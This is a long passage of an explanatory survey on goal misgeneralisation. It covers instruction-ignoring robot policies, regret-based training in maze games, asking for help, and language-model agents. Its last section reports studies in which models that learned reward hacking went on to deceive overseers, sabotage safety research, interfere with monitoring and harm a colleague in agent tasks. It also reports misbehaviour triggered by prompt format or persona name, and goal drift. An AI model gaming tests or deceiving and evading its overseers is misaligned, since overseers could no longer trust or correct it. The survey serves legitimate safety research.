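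| Table | Instruction | In training? | Policy that follows the instruction | Policy that goes by the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | Fetch the soup | Yes | Soup (right) | Soup (right) |
| Wooden | Fetch the sauce | No | Sauce (right) | Soup (wrong) |
| White | Fetch the soup | No | Soup (right) | Sauce (wrong) |
| White | Fetch the sauce | Yes | Sauce (right) | Sauce (right) |

Both policies succeed every time in training, so the results don't favour the one that follows the instruction. If the tester then swaps the instructions, that policy still succeeds every time, while the policy that goes by the table always fails. With a blank instruction, the policy that goes by the table behaves as before, as OpenVLA-OFT did. If training had included all four combinations equally often, that policy would have failed half the time, and further training would have corrected it.

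Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, put this argument in mathematical form. They write H(ℓ | v) for the uncertainty that remains about the instruction ℓ once the image v is known. If this is at most some small number ε, then:

0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ ε

H(a | v) is the lowest training error a policy can reach when it predicts the action a from the image v alone, and H(a | v, ℓ) is the lowest it can reach when it also has the instruction ℓ. They differ by at most ε, because the instruction can help only by supplying information that the image lacks.

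In the example, the instruction can always be predicted from the table, so ε is zero. If all four combinations of table and instruction are equally common, the table gives no information about the instruction and ε is 1 bit. If 5% of the training runs at each table use the other instruction, ε is about 0.29 bits, and a policy that ignores the instruction still succeeds 95% of the time.

The inequality shows that a network loses little by ignoring the instruction, but not that it will ignore it. To argue that it will, Xu and colleagues also claim that a policy using only images is simpler and therefore easier to learn. The blank-instruction and goal-replacement tests support this claim for the LIBERO models.

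Learning from recordings is also difficult because each recording contains many images but only one instruction, and once the arm is visibly moving towards the soup, the image reveals the instruction. Suppose the arm trains on all four combinations, and its direction reveals the target after the first tenth of each recording. The remaining uncertainty about the target then averages only 0.1 bits per image. A policy that ignores the instruction would have a low training error, yet it would fetch the wrong object half the time. Training on the outcome avoids this weakness, because an agent gets no reward for moving smoothly towards the wrong object.

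XLand's task generator can combine a world with a huge number of games, so during training the agent can seldom tell from its view which game it is playing, and it would constantly lose reward if it ignored its formula. In SIMA 2's training, the same scene could also come with different instructions. For some of the recordings, one person watched the game and gave live instructions to another, who played. For the later reinforcement learning stage, the team placed people in random game situations and asked them to suggest several tasks that could be done from there.

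The XLand agents and the robot arms differ in other ways, so comparing them does not prove that the pairing of scenes and goals explains their different results. XLand's goals are exact formulas, while the arms receive instructions in ordinary language. The XLand agent trained on 700,000 games, whereas LIBERO's group of object tasks has ten tasks with 50 recordings each. XLand uses reinforcement learning, while most of the robot models learn by imitation. Language and imitation are less likely to be the main causes, because SIMA 2 also takes instructions in ordinary language and learned largely from recordings of people. A direct test would train the same robot model twice on equal amounts of data, once with one goal per scene and once with several.

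### Teaching robots to use the instruction

More varied scenes are not enough to solve the problem. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 recordings with new camera positions, lighting, backgrounds, distracting objects and instruction wordings. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall score on their benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. But they made the recordings by replaying the original movements in altered scenes, so the goal of each task stayed the same. A policy that ignored the instruction could have learned just as well from these recordings.

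Xu and colleagues change the structure of the model instead. Their method splits the policy into two parts:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π_p(a | v) × L(ℓ | v, a)

The first part, π_p, uses only the image and proposes actions that make sense in the scene. The second, L, measures how well each action fits the instruction. The researchers train π_p alone, then hold it fixed while they train L, usually on a separate half of the data. Training L can reduce the error further only by using the instruction.

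As an illustration, suppose the first part gives soup a probability of 0.9 at the wooden table and sauce 0.1, because soup was requested more often there. The instruction is "fetch the sauce", and the second part gives this instruction a score of 0.02 for reaching towards the soup and 0.98 for reaching towards the sauce. The products are 0.018 for soup and 0.098 for sauce, so the arm goes for the sauce with a probability of about 84%. If sauce had never been the target at that table, the first part might give it a probability near zero, and the second part could do little to raise the arm's chance of choosing it.

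Xu and colleagues report that their model generalises better than existing methods to unseen instructions, objects and environments. They also warn that the second part of the model must be trained on varied instructions, or it will fall back on the same shortcut. Their simulated training data provide this variety. Each scene contains four objects picked at random from 25, and the target is picked at random from those four, so the opening image does not reveal which object to fetch.

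### A test that crosses goals and environments

To find out which kind of novelty an agent cannot handle, a tester can combine familiar and new goals with familiar and new environments, as in the four combinations set out at the start for the delivery robot. For a robot arm, the test could work as follows:

1. Before training, set aside some target objects and some rooms.
2. Test all four combinations with the same number of trials, and keep the starting positions and distracting objects the same across them.
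3. Whenever the goal is new, leave a familiar target within reach, so that an arm that ignores the instruction has something to fetch.
4. Record which object the arm fetches, if any, as well as whether it succeeds.
5. Repeat the trials with a blank instruction. If the arm still succeeds as often, its success is not evidence that it uses the instruction.

The third step makes every trial with a new goal a distinguishing level for the proxy goal of repeating the training task. The fourth step separates an arm that fetches the old object from one that drops the new object, although both would count as failures.

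Existing benchmarks leave out some combinations of task and environment. Zhou and colleagues' LIBERO-PRO changes tasks and environments separately, but never combines a changed task with any other change, because some of the resulting tasks would be impossible to carry out. Xu and colleagues' simulated pick-and-place test includes unseen objects in both familiar and unseen environments, but not familiar objects in unseen environments. The *APT* trials also leave out that combination.

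A tester cannot safely predict how an agent will perform with a new goal in a new environment from separate tests of each. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, such as new lighting with a moved camera, and repeated each test 2,000 times. The model consistently did worse than it would have if the two changes had acted independently. None of these pairs included a new goal, but there is no obvious reason to expect the effects of new goals and new environments to be more independent.

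Averaging the four results would hide the information that the test was designed to produce. The success rates below are illustrative.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar goal, familiar environment | 96% | 60% |
| Familiar goal, new environment | 88% | 44% |
| New goal, familiar environment | 3% | 48% |
| New goal, new environment | 1% | 36% |
| Average | 47% | 47% |

Robot A is skilled and copes well with new rooms, but it ignores its instructions, so it needs training in which the same scene comes with different goals. Robot B usually tries to do what it is told but is clumsy, so it needs more practice at handling objects. Someone who saw only the average would have no reason to train them differently.

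Real benchmarks can hide the problem more thoroughly because they often contain few or no new goals. The LIBERO-Plus benchmark has 10,030 tasks, and none of its seven kinds of change gives the robot a different goal. OpenVLA-OFT scores 69.6% on this benchmark, although the model's success rate fell nearly to zero in the separate goal-replacement test. If Fei and colleagues added 1,000 tasks with replaced goals and the model failed every one, its overall score would still be 63.3%.

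Stooke and colleagues avoided a single average in XLand for a similar reason, since an average can hide complete failure on tasks that make up a small part of the test. They instead ranked each agent's scores from worst to best and compared agents at every percentile up to the median. One agent counted as better than another only if it scored at least as high at all of these percentiles and higher at one or more. This method would expose Robot A's near-total failure on half of its trials, but it wouldn't show that new goals were the cause, so the tester would still have to report the four combinations separately.

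## Training on the situations where the wrong goal fails

A test can show that an agent has learned the wrong goal, but correcting it takes more training in situations where that goal loses reward. Those situations may be rare, and designers who haven't noticed the wrong goal won't know which ones to add. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that ordinary training can fail to correct the goal if these situations are rare enough, and test methods that search for such situations automatically.

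### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main example is a version of the corner maze in which the intended goal is for a mouse to find the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. When the cheese is in that corner, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. They call this a non-distinguishing level. Training on such levels never discourages the mouse from heading for the corner.

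When the cheese is not in the corner, a mouse can pursue the corner perfectly and never touch the cheese. Such a level is called distinguishing. V_R(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal R. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible V_R. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because no policy can earn any return.

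The regret of a policy in a level is the return it misses:

G_R(π; θ) = max over π′ of V_R(π′; θ) − V_R(π; θ)

The remaining quantities are α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β, their share when the agent is in use. Goal misgeneralisation is a particular risk when α is close to 0, and matters most when β is close to 1.

### What each training objective permits

Real training never finds exactly the best policy, so the theorems allow it to stop anywhere within a margin ε of the best. The theorem about average return scales returns to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that meets the training criterion:

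V_R(π; training) ≥ max over π′ of V_R(π′; training) − ε

In use, this policy is the best possible for the proxy goal, and by the intended goal it falls short by more than βC:

V_R(π; use) < max over π′ of V_R(π′; use) − βC

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α.

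The other theorem replaces the average with the worst case. Here Λ is any mixture of levels, and an adversary picks the mixture that gives the policy the most regret. Suppose training stops within ε of the lowest worst-case regret:

max over Λ of G_R(π; Λ) ≤ min over π′ of [max over Λ of G_R(π′; Λ)] + ε

Then, whatever the values of α and β, the policy does almost as well as possible in use:

V_R(π; use) ≥ max over π′ of V_R(π′; use) − ε

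The proof relies on the mouse seeing the whole maze. One policy can then be optimal in every level, so the lowest worst-case regret is zero. Any policy that meets the criterion therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level.

Suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and that training stops within 0.02 of the best result. For simplicity, assume also that the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, that every maze is solvable, and that the corner-seeking mouse never finds the cheese by accident.

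| | Mouse that seeks the cheese | Mouse that seeks the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Average return in training | 1 | 0.99 |
| Shortfall from the best average | 0 | 0.01 |
| Worst-case regret | 0 | 1 |
| Average return if every level in use is distinguishing | 1 | 0 |

The mouse that ignores the cheese falls only 0.01 short of the best average return, so it passes a criterion that allows a shortfall of 0.02. It fails the regret criterion because the adversary can always choose levels where the cheese is away from the corner, which makes the mouse's worst-case regret 1. If the share of distinguishing levels rose to 5%, this mouse would fail on average return too, but a mouse that ignores the cheese in two fifths of those levels would still pass, with an average of 0.98. A mouse that meets the regret criterion has to reach the cheese at least 98% of the time in every maze.

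The theorem about average return shows that a policy with the wrong goal can satisfy the training criterion, but not that training will produce one. Which policy training produces depends on factors such as how easily the network learns each feature. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse for the regret criterion: any policy that stays within ε of the best under every possible mixture of levels must meet that criterion.

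The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot see everything. Suppose a delivery robot sometimes enters a building where reception is behind one of two identical doors, and it has time to try only one. Its worst-case regret there is at least 0.5. A policy with a regret of 0.5 everywhere else would then also minimise the worst case, even if it ignored a clearly visible reception desk half the time. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how learning stalls once the agent reaches this limit, because the adversary picks only levels where regret cannot fall any further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest solving this with a refinement like the one Beukman's team proposes, which would keep reducing regret in the remaining levels.

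Training on the levels where the agent's return is lowest rewards the adversary for choosing impossible levels. In the corner maze, about 80% of the levels that such an adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. Mice trained with this adversary performed poorly even in ordinary mazes. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero on an impossible level.

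### How a program finds high-regret levels

The practical methods come from unsupervised environment design, a technique introduced in 2020 in which one program, the teacher, chooses levels for another, the student. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that if the teacher tries to maximise the student's regret and the two reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, the student's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends the technique so that the teacher chooses pairs of tasks and levels, rather than levels alone.

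Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three methods:

- **Domain randomisation** is the ordinary approach. It draws training levels at random from a fixed distribution.
- **Prioritised level replay** keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It alternates between scoring new random levels by their estimated regret and training the agent on stored ones, and it keeps the levels with the highest scores.
- **ACCEL** does the same but also makes small random changes to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and scores the results. In the main experiments, these changes never moved the cheese, so they could copy a distinguishing level but not create one from an ordinary level.

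Calculating regret exactly requires the best policy for each level, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes as intractable in complex environments, so researchers usually estimate regret instead. In these experiments, the researchers took the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level and subtracted its current average return there. For comparison, they also wrote a program that solves each maze and gives the exact best return.

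### What the experiments found

The three games were the corner maze, the maze with cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. In keys and chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as reference points. After training, each agent played 256 levels from the generator of distinguishing levels.

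In the corner maze, domain randomisation needed about 10% of training levels to be distinguishing to avoid the failure. Every regret-based method avoided it at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every share above zero, even at one level in 100,000. Prioritised replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

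The teacher's choice of levels supports the theory's explanation. In nearly every case, it picked distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution, which gave the agent a stronger incentive to learn the intended goal. The search roughly doubled the running time, from about 40 to 80 minutes in the two cheese mazes, because it required playing extra levels to score them.

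A low score in distinguishing levels could also mean that an agent was incompetent, so the researchers ran two checks. First, they tested the agents in ordinary levels, where all did well except those trained only on distinguishing levels of keys and chests. Second, they scored the agents in distinguishing levels by the proxy goal, which they had never used as a reward. As the intended score fell, the proxy score rose, and the mice still reached the corner or the dish. In keys and chests, where the proxy is harder to define, the researchers counted the keys an agent was carrying. An agent with more than three was probably collecting keys it could not use.

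More training helped only a little. In the dish maze, domain randomisation gradually overcame the failure at a share of 0.1%, but this took more than 200 million steps. At lower shares, agents trained with domain randomisation for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million.

The result in the dish maze also depends heavily on what the agent can easily perceive. The researchers deliberately made the dish conspicuous by giving the network six copies of its position and only one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. The shares at which training fails are therefore specific to these games, and 1% or 10% may not be safe elsewhere.

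The regret-based methods also left some failures uncorrected. When the researchers kept a maze's walls fixed and moved the cheese to each of 122 positions, some trained mice failed to reach it in particular places. The clearest failure came in keys and chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. The estimate compares the agent with its own best past result in a level, and an agent that hoards keys is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance when there are few chests. If the agent has never done well in a level, its estimated regret there is low, so the teacher is unlikely to choose that level again and the habit can persist.

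Later work has tried to improve the estimates. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found that existing measures fail to identify challenging levels, and introduced a measure that outperformed them. *Dreaming in Code* instead favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. For goal misgeneralisation, this could have the same weakness as the estimate in keys and chests. If the mouse never goes to the cheese, a level that distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one would look too hard rather than useful.

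### What the method assumes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the program finds them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. They do not assume that anyone knows the proxy goal in advance.

The guarantee covers only levels that the teacher can produce. When training contained no distinguishing levels and ACCEL's changes could not create any, ACCEL had none to amplify. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese anywhere, it prevented the failure even when training started with no distinguishing levels. But someone had to write a rule for moving the cheese. Designers who had never thought about the location of reception could easily build a simulator that always places it beside the main entrance, and no search within that simulator would reveal that a robot was heading for the entrance rather than reception.

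The paper suggests simulators, generative models and learned world models as sources of varied levels. A learned world model may have gaps, as did the models that Nam and colleagues trained on one expert's habits. If the world model wrongly predicts what happens when the agent does something unusual, it may be least reliable in the levels that matter most.

The need for a correct reward is a more serious limit, because the search can magnify errors. Suppose that in 1% of the simulated buildings, the sensor that scores a robot's deliveries wrongly gives credit for parcels left in the lobby and none for parcels taken to reception. A robot with the intended goal would appear to have high regret in those buildings. Ordinary training would use them about 1% of the time, but a regret-based teacher would choose them repeatedly and train the robot to leave parcels in the lobby. Abdel Sadek and colleagues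 acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases, and suggest treating the goal there as uncertain in future work.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes representing the intended behaviour by a range of requirements instead of a single criterion, so that an error in one requirement would not define the whole goal. Each requirement has its own loss function, examples and acceptable level of loss. The guarantees are still relative to the chosen requirements, and the paper leaves open when success on a limited number of them implies success on others that the system has not trained on.

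Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect their approach to improve as AI does, because a more capable system would be a better adversary. This is plausible for the search, since a stronger teacher and better estimates clearly helped in the experiments. But a stronger adversary would not fix mistakes in the reward, and would be better at finding them and training the agent on them.

### Remedies that need less from training

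Three other approaches drop at least one of these assumptions but need something else in return.

| Approach | Needs distinguishing levels before use? | Needs a correct reward in them? | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-based training | Yes, to train on | Yes | A good estimate of regret |
| Asking a supervisor for help | No | No | A supervisor, and a way to recognise when to ask |
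| Feedback from a language model | Yes, to collect behaviour for the model to judge | No | A language model that judges the behaviour correctly |
| Extrapolating several candidate goals | Yes, without rewards | No | The right goal among the candidates, and usually a person to choose it |

Asking for help has received the most attention since 2025. In the 2024 CoinRun experiment by Trinh and colleagues, any amount of expert help improved the agent's results, even though the agent usually asked too late. A program that looked for anomalies in the agent's internal features did better than the measures of uncertainty, but only about as well as asking at random. Programs trained directly on the altered levels did far better than all of these methods, so there was much to gain from asking at the right time.

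Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, ran a much larger test of 23 methods in 19 environments. The agent could hand control to an expert and take it back, with a penalty for each step of help, but it never met the expert in training. No method was best in more than 3 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 environments, a program trained under the test conditions did substantially better than these methods. In 15, programs that decided when to ask did better with the raw observations than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Training an agent to do a task alone therefore does not seem to give it an easily readable signal of when it needs help.

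These results concern competence more than goals. For example, the benchmark's CoinRun levels are harder in testing than in training, which is different from moving the coin. An agent that struggles with a hard jump may be uncertain about its next action, while one confidently pursuing the wrong goal may not be.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable under standard conditions, the agent's regret and its rate of asking can both approach zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an agent that performs nearly as well as its mentor and gradually becomes self-sufficient, even when some mistakes cannot be undone.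 This agent asks for help when its situation is too far from anything it has experienced, so it needs a suitable measure of distance. For the CoinRun agent, a distance based on its internal features would be a poor choice, because a level with the coin in the middle would look familiar to an agent that does not represent the coin.

The other two approaches date from before 2025, and researchers tested each in a single game. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, paused an agent's training in the corner maze after two thirds of its 75 million steps and showed its behaviour to GPT-4, a language model. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the training mazes did not separate the cheese from its location. They then recorded the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, had GPT-4 choose between the runs in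 about 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model on the choices. The agent finished its training in the original mazes with this new reward.

The agent did better than an ordinarily trained agent in seven of ten versions of the maze and equally well in the other three. The versions differed in how far from the corner the cheese could lie during training. The agent showed no gain in the hardest case, where the cheese was always in the corner. For the last stage of training, it returned to mazes where both goals lead to the same place, so even a perfect reward model would have scored the two goals alike. GPT-4 had identified the ambiguity, but the agent had no experience in that stage that resolved it.

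Armstrong and colleagues used their ACE method on CoinRun in 2023. Their agent explored 50 levels without reward, spending 50 steps in each. The coin was placed at random in these levels. ACE compared images from these levels with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at an image that each candidate scored highly and chose between them. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the chosen candidate. It collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. A "prudent" version, which pursued the average of the two candidates without a person choosing between them, collected it in 65.42%.

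The person supplied one bit of information, so this method required the least supervision of the three. But the choice was easy because there were only two candidates and pictures could show the difference between them. If neither candidate had been the intended goal, the person could not have chosen it. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot readily check how often it would find the intended goal in a more complex environment.

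## Language models trained in conversation and used as agents

Much of the safety training for language models has consisted of conversations, in which someone makes a request and the model learns to reply well. People now also use these models as agents that run code, search files and send messages over many steps, so developers often rely on safety training that omits some of the most important situations. If a model behaves well in conversation but uses the same skills to do harm as an agent, a lack of ability cannot explain the difference.

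### Safety training that worked in chat but not in agent tasks

The main evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat and then tried to correct it. The experiment had five stages:

1. They started with a model that had only learned to predict text.
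2. They taught it ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it on invented documents about them or by describing them in its prompt.
3. They trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model earned reward when its program passed automatic tests, but loopholes let a program pass without solving the problem.
4. They tested the model's behaviour in unrelated situations, including both conversations and agent tasks.
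5. They gave it safety training on chat-style prompts, which rewards the replies that people prefer, and tested it again.

The model learned to use the loopholes, which is known as reward hacking. The flaw was in the reward, which depended on passing tests rather than on writing working programs. But the model also began to deceive its overseers, reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research, none of which the training had rewarded. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

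Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the safety training reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests but left up to 70% of the earlier misalignment on agent tasks. The 70% is a share of the original rate on the test where the largest share remained. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 40% of runs on that test would still do so in 28%.

Chat-style prompts give a model few chances to misbehave as an agent, so training on them can do little to discourage such misbehaviour. The maze agents probably kept their earlier targets for a similar reason.

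MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried other remedies.

| Remedy | What changes in training | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-style safety training | The model learns to reply well to chat-like prompts. | No misalignment in chat; up to 70% remains in agent tasks |
| More varied safety training | The safety prompts cover a wider range of situations. | Effective |
| Preventing cheating | The model never learns to use the loopholes. | Effective |
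| Inoculation prompting | The prompt says during training that cheating is acceptable. | Misalignment falls by 75–90%, although the model still cheats |
| Inoculation added afterwards | Researchers insert that prompt into finished transcripts and train on them. | Misalignment persists, especially in agent tasks |

MacDiarmid and colleagues explain inoculation prompting by suggesting that a model learns from ordinary text that cheating goes with other kinds of bad behaviour, so learning to cheat makes the others more likely too. A prompt that permits cheating weakens this link. Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude.

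### Attempts to reproduce the result

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights or its training tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Their models regularly learned to cheat, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent. The table shows how often the smallest model, Olmo 7B, misbehaved in two runs that differed only in their random seed.

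| Test | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Questions about alignment | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Agent task: interfering with a monitoring system | 4% | 10% |
| Agent task: harming a colleague to its own advantage | 65% | 39% |

These models had no chat-style safety training after they learned to cheat, yet they behaved far worse in one agent task than in conversation. Safety training therefore cannot be the only cause of such a gap. The first run also misbehaved 16 times as often in one agent task as in the other, so the difference is not simply between chat and agent work. Olmo 7B's overall increase in misalignment is uncertain, because a version trained without loopholes also became somewhat more misaligned. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting.

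Jose and Stastny (2026) got clearer results in *Shallow Beliefs* with a larger open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose incorrect tests rewarded cheating. Misalignment rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat, and inoculation prompting kept it close to the level in models that never cheated.

Before it learned to cheat, the model was also trained on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. It then expressed this view when questioned and held to it in debate. But after learning to cheat, it scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than models that had not seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36). The model's stated opinion of cheating was therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change its behaviour.

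### Training in conversation that did carry over

Good behaviour taught in conversation can also extend to agent work. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously unethical actions in fictional agent scenarios. They concluded that the main cause was safety data that was almost entirely chat without tools.

They first tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios in which the model behaved well. This reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the model also explained its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts, with 85 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), reduced it to about 1%.

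They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model takes no action in these conversations, but training on 3 million tokens of them worked as well on the agent tests as training on the 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to those tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The results depended on the quality of the replies. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the replies to fit its constitution, a document describing its intended character, misalignment was 19%.

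Kutasov and colleagues also made the chat training more varied by adding tool descriptions and more complex instructions to existing exercises. This helped the model improve somewhat faster on the agent tests, even though the tools were never useful for the requests.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with other companies' models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before the usual training on example conversations, they trained each model on documents explaining how it should behave and why. The conversations had only one exchange each, yet misalignment on agent tests fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. When the models were trained without the documents, on conversations that included the model's reasoning, the rates were 48% and 14% respectively.

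A smaller experiment suggests why the documents help. Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same conversations, which expressed preferences for certain cheeses. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that justified these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that justified them by American values. The first copy then preferred affordable items in areas such as art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American opinions. The cheese conversations were consistent with both values, just as the maze with red doors was consistent with two goals, and the documents influenced which value the model learned.

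Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested a related method by teaching gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. The model then cheated less on short text tasks, but about as often as before on one set of agent programming tasks.

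Khursheed and colleagues next trained both versions on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of test problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the version with the rules also learned to cheat. That version still cheated less than the original on the short text tasks, so the rules continued to affect its behaviour there.

### An agent drawn to a useless key

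Safety training can compete with an agent's instructions, and the text a model was pretrained on may do so too. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a possible example in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave gpt-oss-20b a complete map of a gridworld and told it to move one step at a time to a goal square.

In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key. It succeeded in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were the best available. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless and the task easier. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of its moves that were not the best available, 75% were towards the key.

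In a third version, the agent could choose between two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, which shows a preference but not a mistake, because the detour added no distance. The agent succeeded 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that its instructions do not always override this association. The behaviour resembles that of the agent in the keys and chests game, but hoarding keys had helped that agent earn reward in training, and the language model nearly always reached its goal when there was no door. The prompt also explained what keys and doors do, which may have made the key seem relevant. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model is drawn to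 the key, but not that a learned goal replaced the instructed one.

### Keeping an instructed goal over a long task

An agent can start with the right goal and gradually abandon it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift and tested for it by having models manage a fund's investments. A model's instructions might tell it to maximise profit while simulated emails and news articles urge it to reduce emissions. The shares it can buy differ in which goal they serve. All four models they tested drifted to some degree.

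Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift at each step as:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that serve the goal − money in the other shares) / total budget

Drift is 0 if the whole budget serves the instructed goal and 1 if it all serves the other goal. An agent that puts 80% of its budget in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2.

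Over 30 steps under pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models GPT-4o-mini's record after it had drifted and had them take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued its drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the instructed goal.

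A model's record of its own past actions can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched.

Some of this drift occurred without the model adopting a different goal. In tests where the goal changed partway through, some models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old shares. GPT-5-mini also drifted unless its instructions said explicitly that it had to use the entire budget, including the shares it already held. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients, most models recovered from a drifting record much better than in the investment tests. A record of someone else's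 choices can therefore change which goal a capable model pursues, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the task. The newest models in these tests date from 2025.

### One wrong goal or several triggered behaviours

The goal "move right" predicts most of what the CoinRun agent does. It is harder to find a short goal that predicts as much for a language model that behaves well in chat, harms a colleague in one agent task and usually behaves well in another.

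A language model trained in conversation and used as an agent might have a single wrong goal, such as getting a high score by any means, and misbehave only where that would help achieve it. Or it might have learned several behaviours, each triggered by features of the setting. Dubiński and colleagues tested how much those features matter by changing the form of a question without changing its subject.

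In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When the prompt included an added instruction to format answers as Python code, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%. The code format resembles the training examples, but it does not make a harmful answer more useful for any obvious goal.

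Once triggered, the misbehaviour extended beyond code to harmful advice and deception on unrelated subjects, so a trigger can bring out something more like a different character than a single bad habit. The triggers can also be hard to guess. In a test of inoculation prompting, instructions that meant the opposite of the training prompt sometimes triggered the behaviour that prompt was meant to contain.

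A model's behaviour can also depend on the name it is given. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same agent scenario with different names for the AI in it. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the name was not Claude, although the name changed neither its abilities nor what it could gain.

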